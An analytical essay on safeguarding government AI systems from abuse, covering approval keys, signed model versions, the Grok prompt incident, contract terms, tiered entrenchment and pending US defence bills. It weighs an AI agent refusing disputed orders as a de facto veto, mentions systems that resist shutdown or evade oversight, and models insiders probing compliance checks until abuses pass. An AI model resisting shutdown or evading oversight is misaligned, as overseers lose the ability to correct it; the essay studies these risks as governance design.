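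After the Golden Boys' attack, Compound became safer largely by relying on a few people it trusted. It gave a guardian the power to cancel proposals and lent 250,000 COMP in voting power to eight active members. Goverland reports that average turnout rose from 508,000 votes to 713,000, but the rise is smaller than the number of votes lent, so it may not mean that anyone else became more active.

### Time to leave

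Some delays exist mainly to give users time to leave before a change takes effect. A rollup is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on a larger blockchain. Its operators can often change the software that controls users' money, and *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) finds that many can do so instantly. It recommends at least 30 days' notice of any non-emergency change that affects withdrawals, so that users can withdraw under the old rules.

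The notice must last longer than a withdrawal takes. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) argues that even then, a timelock alone is not enough. An operator who could also delay withdrawals might do so until the notice ran out.

Letting members leave with their share of the assets protects a minority without giving it a veto. In 2023 a large group of members left Nouns DAO and took their share of its treasury. But this works only for things people can divide. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that members can't each take away a share of a lending program's settings. The same is true of a police force's AI system.

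### How far the comparison holds

The most obvious difference is that DAO votes are for sale. Anyone can buy a majority anonymously, use it and sell it again, so judging by DAO takeovers would overstate the danger to a parliament elected by millions. DAO takeovers may be a better guide to the danger for small panels of approvers. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that 13 delegates control more than half of Compound's delegated votes, so its electorate looks more like a committee. A leader who wants to win over a committee of that size can offer jobs or make threats instead of buying tokens.

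Most blockchain attackers also had different goals from a leader who removes limits on government AI. They were thieves who wanted to leave quickly, while such a leader usually wants to stay in power. The person who took over Tornado Cash gave up control within a week. Steem is the closest parallel, because the winning side stayed in charge and later took its opponents' property.

DAO members can normally see every proposal, but a government may keep a change secret until the delay is over. Citizens also can't withdraw from a state's AI. Someone who dislikes a new rule on police surveillance remains subject to it unless they emigrate, and even then the government keeps their data. So the delay must be long enough for somebody to cancel the change. A three-month delay would do little good in a country where only the ruling party could cancel the change.

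The last difference is that DAOs exist inside states, and some depend on those states to police the people who hold their keys. SuperRare, a DAO that runs an art market, checks the identity of candidates for its key-holding group, which would make it possible to prosecute a member who stole. States can also use key holders for their own purposes. Elem and Talmon report that in January 2026 Tether, a company that issues digital dollars, froze $182 million in accounts linked to Venezuela's state oil company. Whatever prompted that freeze, a government can order a company under its jurisdiction to use such a power.

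No higher authority protects the key holders when the government wants to change the rule. If changes to a military AI system needed signatures from five of nine officials, the software would reject a change with only four, but it couldn't detect whether the fifth official had signed under threat of arrest. A leader could also dismiss officials who refused and give their keys to others. A DAO's software can enforce a threshold or a delay on its own, but a government's key holders also need courts and police willing to protect them from their own government.

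## Controlling changes to the AI system itself

Requiring signatures from five of nine officials does little to protect an AI system if an engineer can change it without asking any of them. After a legislature votes, several people have to turn the new rule into something the software can use, and any of them can get it wrong or leave it out.

### From a legal text to a running model

Suppose a legislature decides that government AI may search private messages only with a judge's warrant, where an official's approval used to be enough. The agency's lawyers work out what counts as a search. The developer adds the requirement to the model specification and writes training examples, some with a valid warrant and some without. While engineers retrain the model, the agency adds a temporary instruction to the system prompt. Testers then check that the new version refuses searches without a warrant,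 and the agency releases it to staff.

Changes to the specification have the widest effect. According to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026), developers use it to generate training data and then to grade the model, so one edit affects everything a later model learns. The specification is in plain English, so a political aide could edit it without technical help. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a stand-alone document that works this way, and no outside body settles disputes over what either document means.

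| Stage | How behaviour can change while the law stays the same | How the law can change while behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Legal interpretation | Lawyers decide that ranking messages is not "searching" them | Lawyers decide that the old practice already complies |
| Specification | The developer softens a clause | Nobody tells the developer about the new law |
| Training | The examples teach something the specification doesn't contain | The agency keeps using a model trained under the old law |
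| System prompt and permissions | An operator adds an instruction or opens another database | The old instruction stays in the prompt |
| Testing | Testers accept more failures | Old tests keep rewarding the old behaviour |
| Release | The agency switches to a less restricted model | A classified network gets the update months late |

A law-following agent that looks up statutes for itself would skip some of these stages. O'Keefe and colleagues note that current models can already use search tools to consult statutes, case law and other sources on the web. But a model on a classified network can't search the web, so someone has to load a copy of the law for it. That person could change what the model obeys by editing the copy.

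Some models are also meant to keep certain limits whatever the law says. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. A model trained this way might still refuse to search opposition legislators' messages after a parliament friendly to the government made this legal. The limit would then depend on a company, which can rewrite its constitution without a vote and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

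### The change to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated its internal policies. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it.

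xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

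xAI is the only source for the claim that nobody had authorised the change, and it didn't name the person responsible. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February. In July, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports, the company had to undo further changes to the prompt, and this time it didn't blame a rogue employee. Review can stop one person from acting alone, but it does much less when the people in charge want the change.

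Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok answers in public. A model on a military network has far fewer users, and the officials who see its answers may be the ones who asked for the model to be changed.

### Keys, logs, tests and rollback

A stronger system would make the hardware check for approval. A program computes a hash of each version, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Approvers sign the hash with their cryptographic keys, and the government's servers load only versions with enough valid signatures. A log that nobody can edit records each version and who signed it. This system would prevent the trick used at Tornado Cash, where an attacker replaced the approved program after the vote.

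Approvers have to sign the system prompt, the model's permissions and its copy of the law, as well as its weights (the numbers that training produces). If they signed only the weights, an employee could still change the system prompt without approval, as somebody did at xAI.

| Control | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Code review inside companies; two-person rules for handling nuclear weapons | Keys held by people from different branches of government |
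| Signed and logged versions | Signed software is routine. Apple publishes a log of the software on its private AI servers, and its devices won't send data to a server running anything else | A log of government models that legislators or judges can check |
| Independent tests before release | Some developers voluntarily give government institutes early access | A legal duty to pass outside tests before each significant change to a government model |
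| Rollback | Operators can restore an earlier prompt or model if they kept it | Automatic return to the last approved version when an approval lapses |

The Pentagon has adopted parts of this for other software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used. The instruction covers software that people write with AI's help, not changes to the AI models themselves, but the same record-keeping would work for both.

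No government seems to split the keys to an AI model among its branches, and doing so would be hard in the US. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress cannot veto an executive decision, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. A key held by a member of Congress would probably fail for similar reasons. Judges already approve surveillance orders, so a judge could perhaps hold a key for a model that searches messages, but courts would be reluctant to approve changes to weapons. An inspector general could hold a key, but the president can dismiss inspectors general and removed more than a dozen in January 2025. Parliamentary systems may have fewer obstacles.

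Federal testing also stays within the executive branch. The White House's June memorandum gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Two officials then review the methods before any publication. Standard methods would help, but the people who write and review them work for the president whose systems they would test.

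An agency can also avoid a test by deciding that a change is too small to need one. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that under Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons, the services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This rule is reasonable for a gun that hasn't changed, but it lets an official exempt a software update from review by calling it immaterial.

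A leader could use rollback to restore an old version that lacks a newer limit. The servers should therefore require fresh signatures before loading a withdrawn version, as they would for a new one.

### When officials learn how to pass the checks

A less obvious drawback of testing every change is that insiders can learn what the checks allow by trying again and again. Peterson (2026) raises this worry in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, which studies what happens when a government builds careful checks for its AI and then loses power to a leader who wants to abuse them. His formal model concerns the compliance layer, the rules, thresholds and records that turn an AI system's uncertain output into an official decision. The layer either passes or flags each proposed action, and Peterson calls the boundary between these two results the "alignment surface".

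A leader who wants to use a regulator against opponents could draft an enforcement policy and reword it each time the AI review flags it, until it passes. This would be harder with human reviewers, who vary, talk to each other and sometimes leak. A standardised AI system gives consistent feedback, and a trick that works in one office may work in others.

In the simplest version of the model, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through and lasts is

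**P = 1 − (1 − *ρψ*)^(*M* × *N*)**

where *ρ* is the chance that one attempt passes and would do serious damage, *ψ* is the chance that it then stays in place long enough to matter, *M* is the number of attempts at each decision point and *N* is the number of decision points. As an invented example, let *ρψ* be one in a thousand. With 20 attempts at each of 50 decision points, the leader succeeds with probability 0.63. Limiting the leader to two attempts at each reduces that to 0.095. Courts that reversed harmful actions fast enough to halve *ψ* would reduce it only to 0.39.

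Peterson's main result is that stricter codification, meaning more standardised and repeatable checks, can reduce risk at first and increase it later. Early codification makes open lawbreaking easier to catch. Once overseers catch most of it, further codification mainly helps insiders find actions that pass the checks. The following example uses invented numbers in his formula, and total risk is lowest at a fairly modest level of codification.

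| Codification (0 to 1) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes the checks succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

He also shows that pressure to cut costs can push a government past a danger threshold if its safeguards don't grow with its use of AI. Later governments may then undo only part of the change, because rebuilding is expensive.

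This is a theoretical argument with no data behind it, and the reversal depends on its assumptions. Peterson acknowledges that the reversal can disappear if clearer rules shrink the grey area of contested cases fast enough. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it resembles how people rewrite grant applications to fit the scoring criteria.

He doesn't recommend keeping fewer records. In an extended version of the model, records that help overseers always reduce risk, while standard criteria that insiders can learn always increase it. He proposes limiting how many versions political leaders can submit, keeping the people who test separate from those who deploy, and reversing abuses quickly. For a government AI model, this suggests publishing the log of changes but keeping some test cases secret, even from the officials who propose the changes. The log should also include rejected versions,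 since approvers ought to know how many attempts came before the one they are reviewing.

### Two readings of section 2(c)

Section 2(c) of the June memorandum, which stops vendors from disabling military AI, also requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can "materially modify" a system that US forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

This clause is hard to fault as a security measure. A vendor that can update a model without notice could change how it ranks targets, either by mistake or because a foreign intelligence service had recruited an employee. The Grok incident suggests that such an employee might need little access. The clause would also make it harder for a developer to add a secret loyalty to a model already in use.

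The clause can also be read as removing an outside check without replacing it. The White House memorandum doesn't specify which official or branch gives the Federal Government's approval, so in practice someone in the executive will. It also doesn't require a log of approved changes, an outside test or notice to Congress, and it doesn't define "materially". Another clause lets agencies customise models internally, so an agency with the weights could train a model to stop refusing certain orders. Section 2(c) would not apply, because no company or adversary made the change. Fudan University cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

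Both readings are correct, because the clause restrains vendors and foreign spies but not the president. The government could keep the clause's full security benefit and still require an outside signature, or at least notice to a congressional committee, for any change that loosens a limit.

### Contracts that follow the law and contracts that freeze it

A vendor's contract can also determine which version of the law applies to a model. If the contract refers to the law as amended over time, its limits loosen whenever the law does, but if it refers to the law as it stood at signing, the old limits remain until the contract ends.

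OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, says that use of the company's models must meet today's standards on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if laws or policies change. The contract excerpts on the same page don't clearly support this. They allow the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", and they bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In an online question session quoted in *Two quotes from the OpenAI DoW AMA*, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

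Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that American courts would read the phrase differently. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had promised an injured couple free travel for life, and the Supreme Court held that the railway could not honour the promise after Congress banned free passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a clause requiring banks to comply with applicable law meant the law as it developed. Drafters who want a contract to follow the law as it stood at signing normally add an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI's published excerpts contain none. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even a freezing clause would bind the US government.

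They are probably right about the wording, but *Mottley* proves less than they suggest. The railway's promise failed because a new law prohibited it. If the Pentagon loosened its weapons directive, no law would prohibit it from still following the stricter version it had agreed to. *Winstar* also gives vendors some support, since the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks. A clear freezing clause might therefore entitle a vendor to damages or to end the contract, even though it couldn't stop Congress from legislating.

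OpenAI's best evidence is a sentence on testing that cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023. A court might hold the department to the tests in that version, although Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence as only describing the directive. The sentence on human control has no date and refers to "Department policy". The department can change that policy at any time, as *All Lawful Use* notes of many of these rules. Even freezing the policy would achieve little, because the 2023 directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

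The surveillance terms became stronger on 2 March, when OpenAI announced new contract language. Under it, the department understands the contract to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. The new language describes the banned conduct directly, so the ban depends less on what the law says. Anthropic had wanted such terms throughout. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that the company sought explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, whether or not the government considered those uses legal.

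A direct ban avoids arguments about which law applies, but a fair objection is that it lets a company's negotiators set limits on an elected government. It also lasts only as long as the government is willing to buy on those terms. Freezing the terms would preserve mistakes, such as the directive's ageing definitions, along with good limits.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs the safety software itself and keeps "full discretion" over it, and updates the programs that detect forbidden uses. Section 2(c), which came three months later, seems to conflict with these controls, because an update that blocks a new kind of request could count as preventing the system's use or materially modifying it. If the Pentagon applies the clause to this contract, OpenAI will lose much of its practical ability to enforce its limits.

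### When nobody agrees which rule is in force

Even a model that reliably follows the law needs a way to determine which law is valid. Imagine that a speaker has a dozen opposition members removed from the chamber and declares that an amendment has passed with a two-thirds majority. The official gazette publishes the amendment, and the opposition challenges it in court. The next morning, a minister orders an AI agent to search journalists' messages, a search that only the amendment allows.

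The agent could obey the latest published text. This is the simplest policy and close to what officials normally do, since most legal systems treat a law as valid until a court rules otherwise. But a leader could then use an invalid amendment for months before a court struck it down, and the ruling could not undo what people had learned from any messages read in the meantime.

If the agent instead kept following the old rule until a court decided, anyone could delay a valid reform by filing a weak lawsuit. The delay would be especially harmful if the reform corrected a mistake or added a limit that the government's opponents had long wanted.

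The agent could also accept the amendment in general but refuse the disputed act. It would keep processing pensions and translating documents, but decline to search the journalists' messages, record its reason and refer the order to a human. This seems the best of the three policies because it limits the harm of a wrong decision in either direction. It works best for acts that are hard to undo.

Critics can object that any policy except obedience turns the model into a judge that nobody appointed and that can't hear both sides. Its view of the amendment may also reflect choices made by a few employees at the developer. Human officials would disagree about whether to refuse an order, but thousands of copies of one model would all refuse together. If the agency no longer had staff who could do the work, that refusal would amount to a veto. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to consult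 lawyers in hard cases, but a government agent would presumably consult the government's lawyers, who work for the minister.

Obeying an amendment means treating it as valid, so the model can't entirely avoid deciding which text counts. But legislators can make that decision mostly mechanical by setting rules for it in advance. A statute could list a few irreversible acts, such as searching journalists' messages or using armed drones against a crowd. The model would refuse a listed act while a named court considered a challenge to the amendment that allowed it, for at most 90 days unless the court extended the period. To deter weak lawsuits, the refusal could start only after a judge had found the challenge serious. The model would then check whether a judge had made that finding, not whether the amendment was valid. The list and the choice of court would need as much protection as the limits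 themselves, because a leader who could change either could get around the refusal.

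## Which rules to entrench: procedures, prohibitions and tiers

Legislators have to decide which limits on government AI deserve protection from later majorities. They can entrench two kinds of rule. A procedural guarantee specifies how the government must decide. It might require an agency to log every target an AI system proposes, submit the system to independent review, notify the legislature of changes, or name a person who answers for each decision. A substantive prohibition rules out a use of AI no matter how carefully officials consider it. Examples are bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on using it against lawful political opposition.

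### The case for entrenching procedures

The American constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely made the best-known argument for entrenching procedures. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he argued that the US Constitution mostly governs how the country makes decisions and leaves policy choices to elections. Attempts to make a policy permanent have tended to go badly. The original Constitution protected slavery, and the country repealed Prohibition after about 14 years. Ely wanted judges to protect free speech, voting and minorities shut out of politics, and otherwise to leave policy to legislators.

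He was writing about judges, but his reasoning suits AI rules well. A duty to log decisions doesn't depend on how a system works, so it can outlast several generations of technology. Rules about particular kinds of AI become outdated sooner. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, before the act became law, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

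Procedures also help people find mistakes that nobody foresaw. If reviewers see in the logs that a targeting system keeps confusing farm vehicles with missile launchers, they can demand a fix. There is less evidence to show when a prohibition is mistaken, because nobody is allowed to try what it forbids.

Procedures do become outdated, though. Review by senior officials makes sense for a missile that stays the same for years, but it makes less sense for software that engineers update every week.

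### The case for entrenching prohibitions

The main argument for prohibitions is that whoever controls a procedure can approve anything. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, it rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. Its presiding judge told critics in 2013 that, over three months, the court had obtained substantive changes to about a quarter of applications. That is a fair reply, but outsiders couldn't check the figure, and judges loyal to an abusive leader could approve the same share of applications without demanding any changes.

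Breaches of a prohibition are also easier to prove than breaches of a procedure. One order to search an opposition legislator's messages is enough to show that the government broke a ban on such searches. To show that a review was a sham, critics need to know what the reviewers saw and how seriously they took it. Engineers and soldiers can recognise a breach of a ban without asking a lawyer. These advantages are smaller when the forbidden act happens in secret, as surveillance usually does.

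The prohibitions that are easiest to check tend to be narrow. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A law requiring this wouldn't stop a president from launching missiles in response to a false warning from an AI system. Even a ban this narrow has opponents. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the US might need an automated system to retaliate if an attack left its leaders too little time to respond.

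Procedures and prohibitions overlap. Laurence Tribe argued against Ely in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that nobody can design a fair process without first deciding which people and interests count. A prohibition on using AI against lawful opposition also protects the elections and arguments through which people correct other mistakes, so Ely's reasoning supports entrenching it. His reasoning gives much less support to entrenching a ban on AI-written tax decisions, because one parliament could lift that ban and the next could restore it.

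Whether a rule is a procedure or a prohibition therefore matters less than whether losing it would make later mistakes harder to correct.

### Detailed rules that change often

Mila Versteeg and Emily Zackin describe a rival way to control officials in *Constitutions Unentrenched* (2016). US state constitutions and many national ones are long, detailed and often amended. Alabama's 1901 constitution, for example, gained more than 900 amendments. Versteeg and Zackin argue that these texts restrain officials through specific instructions, which voters or legislators update when officials find a way around them. Detailed instructions leave officials and judges less room for interpretation.

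This approach is appealing for AI because a rule's wording can become outdated within a few years. The annual US defence bill already works a little like this, since Congress can use it to close loopholes each year.

The method depends on who writes the instructions. The Pentagon's weapons directive is detailed and easy to amend, but the department writes it for itself. Having the legislature write the rules would be little better if it obeys the leader. In every US state except Delaware, voters must approve constitutional amendments that the legislature proposes, so a governor with a loyal legislature still has to persuade the public. National rules on AI rarely have a similar check, and few voters would want a referendum on test standards for drones.

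### Tiered amendment

A rulebook can combine both methods through tiered amendment, which makes some rules easy to change and others hard. Under South Africa's constitution, three-quarters of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces must agree to change the founding values or this requirement itself. Changing the bill of rights takes two-thirds of the Assembly and six provinces. Most other changes need only two-thirds of the Assembly.

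In December 2021 South Africa's government tried to amend the property clause in the bill of rights to allow the state to take land without compensation. The amendment got 204 votes and needed 267. Parliament later passed an ordinary statute that allows expropriation without compensation in some circumstances. The higher threshold for constitutional amendments protected the clause's wording, but the government still achieved part of its aim through ordinary law.

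Dixon and Landau, who developed the test for abusive amendments, recommend tiers in *Tiered Constitutional Design* (2018). They argue that strict protection for a few essential provisions can guard against abuse while leaving the rest of a constitution flexible. A government that can easily fix routine problems also has less excuse to attack the strict rules. But drafters have to predict which provisions a future leader will target. They will also face pressure to put every group's favourite policy in the top tier, which would make the whole rulebook rigid again.

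### Tiers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or assessing asylum claims, but imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. A new use must fall within one of eight listed areas, such as policing or education, and be at least as risky as the uses already on the list. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, then has three months to object, and either can extend that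 period by another three.

Only new legislation can change the prohibitions or add a new area to the high-risk list. The Commission must propose the legislation, and Parliament and the Council must agree to it. The Commission reviews the list of prohibitions every year.

This division suits a technology that changes quickly. The conditions on removing uses make it harder for the Commission to loosen the rules than to tighten them. The tiers restrain the Commission but not the legislature, which can change any part of the act by its usual procedure.

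The legislature did so in 2026. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August, but the Commission argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready. In November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. They postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

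The Omnibus both tightened the prohibitions and delayed the procedures, about eight months after the Commission proposed it. The delay may have been justified, but it left people without the act's protections, such as those against a faulty policing system, for at least another 16 months. A legislature can weaken a procedural guarantee this way without changing its wording, so entrenchment should also cover the date a rule takes effect.

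The act doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its tiers don't cover many of the uses that a leader could most easily abuse.

### Sorting the Senate committee's clauses

The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill covers those military uses. The committee has published a summary of the bill's AI clauses, most of which are procedural, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes some of the prohibitions.

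| Clause | Kind | How the department could comply without changing much |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Procedure | The reviewers approve everything |
| Realistic testing, overseen by the operational test office | Procedure | The office has too few staff to test thoroughly |
| Records of how systems selected targets | Procedure | Nobody outside the department reads them |
| Repository of failures and near misses | Procedure | Units report few incidents |
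| Operators who can supervise, intervene and take manual control | Design requirement that supports human review | Operators have the controls but only seconds to use them |
| No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Prohibition | An official approves whatever the AI recommends |
| No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Prohibition that depends on a judgement | The department decides what is appropriate |
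| No AI monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of people in the US | Prohibition | Government lawyers find that an exception applies |

Only the nuclear clause comes close to a flat ban. The clause on lethal force is worded as a prohibition, but the department could largely decide what it prohibits through its own procedures.

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the Coons-Reed bill on which the committee largely based its text, shows how much depends on the details of a procedure. Each of the directive's two reviews now needs three senior officials. The bill would give both reviews to a single under secretary, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon entered service. The new procedure would be harder to repeal than the directive, but a leader would have fewer people to replace to control the reviews.

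Each approval under the Coons-Reed bill would last three years and would also cover a "substantially similar variant" of the approved system. Three years is a long time for AI software, although another clause would require appropriate tests after further changes.

The Coons-Reed bill also allows its requirements to be relaxed. The bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo cited in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). The bill's text lets the Secretary of Defense exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors if a review finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them can block the exemption within 30 days.

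This is a good idea in principle, because the secretary could loosen the rule as evidence improves, without a new act of Congress. But under the *Chadha* ruling against congressional vetoes, a court might strike out the committees' veto and leave the secretary's power to grant exemptions in place. It would be safer to require notice and publication of the evidence, and to let the exemption lapse unless Congress approves it by law.

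The bill's surveillance ban has a bigger gap. It bars tracking people in the US without a warrant, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". A government could therefore widen the exception by loosening other surveillance laws. The committee's text is based on this bill, and the Arms Control Association notes that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several other Democratic proposals.

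### Rival bills and the state of negotiations

Senator Mark Kelly contributed the committee's language on "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that his provision would effectively override President Trump's order to rewrite the weapons directive. That slightly overstates its effect, because the statute would set a minimum but the department could still rewrite everything above it and interpret the vague terms. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

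Other proposals mix the two kinds of rule differently:

- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, which the committee's draft leaves out. Her U.S. Senate bill (2026) would also have the Secretary of Defense designate "high-consequence" uses, including support for lethal targeting and surveillance at home.
- Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), sets design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. This would help cover software that recommends targets to a human. UPI reports that the bill also covers surveillance systems.
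- S. 4682, which the official site GovInfo publishes, would require regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets and assess threats manually. An operator who has lost those skills can't exercise much judgment, whatever the law requires.
- Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill in July to bar intentionally lethal strikes without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).
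- An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would prohibit systems that have shown they can resist shutdown or evade oversight, among others.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would instead direct the Pentagon to extend its own directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would address the gap in the directive's coverage of targeting software and let the Pentagon update the details quickly. But the Pentagon would still write the rules that bind it. Negotiators could combine the two versions by putting the main limits in the statute and leaving technical definitions to the directive.

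The full House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version. Staff from both chambers began reconciling the texts in September, according to Legal 500. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Legal 500 still expected a final bill to pass, but no floor vote before December. The senior Democrat on the House committee doubted whether Trump would sign a compromise. Negotiations were still open on 28 November, when Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, urged members to examine the deal more closely.

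If Congress doesn't finish before the new members take office on 3 January 2027, the bill dies and the next Congress has to start again. The party that wrote most of the AI text would then control both chambers, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Congress overrode his veto of the annual defence bill at the end of his first term.

### A rulebook in three tiers

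The following design is for an imaginary country with a 200-member parliament, four-year terms and a written constitution that makes the tiers binding. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Tier 1: core limits | Tier 2: working procedures | Tier 3: technical details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Bans on AI nuclear launch, AI searches of opponents' and journalists' messages, and armed autonomous systems at public gatherings. Duties to keep logs, allow independent review, notify parliament and name a responsible human. All amendment rules, and the reviewers' powers and appointment | How reviews and tests work, deadlines for notice, conditions for waivers | Technical definitions, test standards, lists of covered systems |
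| Threshold | 134 votes, twice | 120 votes | The minister's signature |
| Delay | An election between the votes, with the first vote at least six months before it | 90 days after publication | 30 days after publication, or none if the change only tightens a limit |
| Reviewer | The constitutional court, if 50 members ask | An AI commissioner whom government and opposition choose jointly, who publishes an opinion before the vote | The same commissioner, who moves any change that loosens a limit to tier 2 |

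Tier 1 contains both procedures and prohibitions. It requires independent review, and tier 2 governs how that review works, so parliament can improve the tests but can't easily abolish them. Adding a rule to tier 1 or 2 takes as many votes as removing one from that tier, so a narrow majority can't entrench its own policy. Rules in lower tiers can't narrow the meaning of terms used in higher ones. No official can waive a tier 1 rule, because a waiver power as broad as the one at the Department of Homeland Security would let one person bypass every tier.

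Suppose the leader's party has a legislative majority of 110 seats, and the minister proposes to redefine "autonomous weapon" so that most drones no longer count. The commissioner finds that this loosens a limit and moves the proposal to tier 2, where the party is ten votes short. The design works well in this case because the party can't make the change alone.

With 140 seats, the party can pass the change after 90 days. It can also replace demanding tests with easy ones, as long as some independent review remains. The core limits stay in place until after the next election, but the party could rewrite the election law in the meantime, as Fidesz did. The leader might also refuse to agree on a new commissioner when the old one's term ends. Keeping the old commissioner in office until both sides agree would solve that problem, but it would let the opposition stall in the same way.

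**A false emergency.** The government exaggerates a cyberattack and declares an emergency. It wants to deploy untested drones, search journalists' messages and send armed drones over a dockworkers' demonstration. A temporary change that lapses after 21 days can suspend the tests that tier 2 requires, but no emergency procedure applies to tier 1, so the searches and the use of armed drones over the demonstration remain illegal.

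The bans name the protected people and places directly because, if they protected only "lawful" opposition, parliament could remove the protection by outlawing the strike in an ordinary statute. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a journalist, and police may claim that the demonstration has become an armed attack. The court can reject these claims, but perhaps only after the drones have fired.

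**An outdated technical definition.** Software now ranks targets and assigns weapons to them, but the rules treat only the weapons as autonomous. The three-tier design handles this event best. The minister adds the software to the definition, and the change takes effect at once because the commissioner agrees that it only tightens the rules.

A mixed change is harder to handle, such as a new definition that might cover targeting software but drop an old category of missile. The commissioner can split it, letting the software clause take effect and sending the missile clause to parliament. But if the software clause brings in hundreds of programs, the review office may fall behind, and officials will ask for waivers. Tier 2 needs to limit those waivers without making urgent work impossible.

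**A prohibition can prove harmful.** For example, terrorists might start attacking festivals with swarms of small drones, and the only effective defence might be an armed system that shoots the drones down faster than a human can react. The tier 1 ban on armed autonomous systems at gatherings would forbid that defence. Its drafters wanted to protect crowds from their own government and didn't think of this case.

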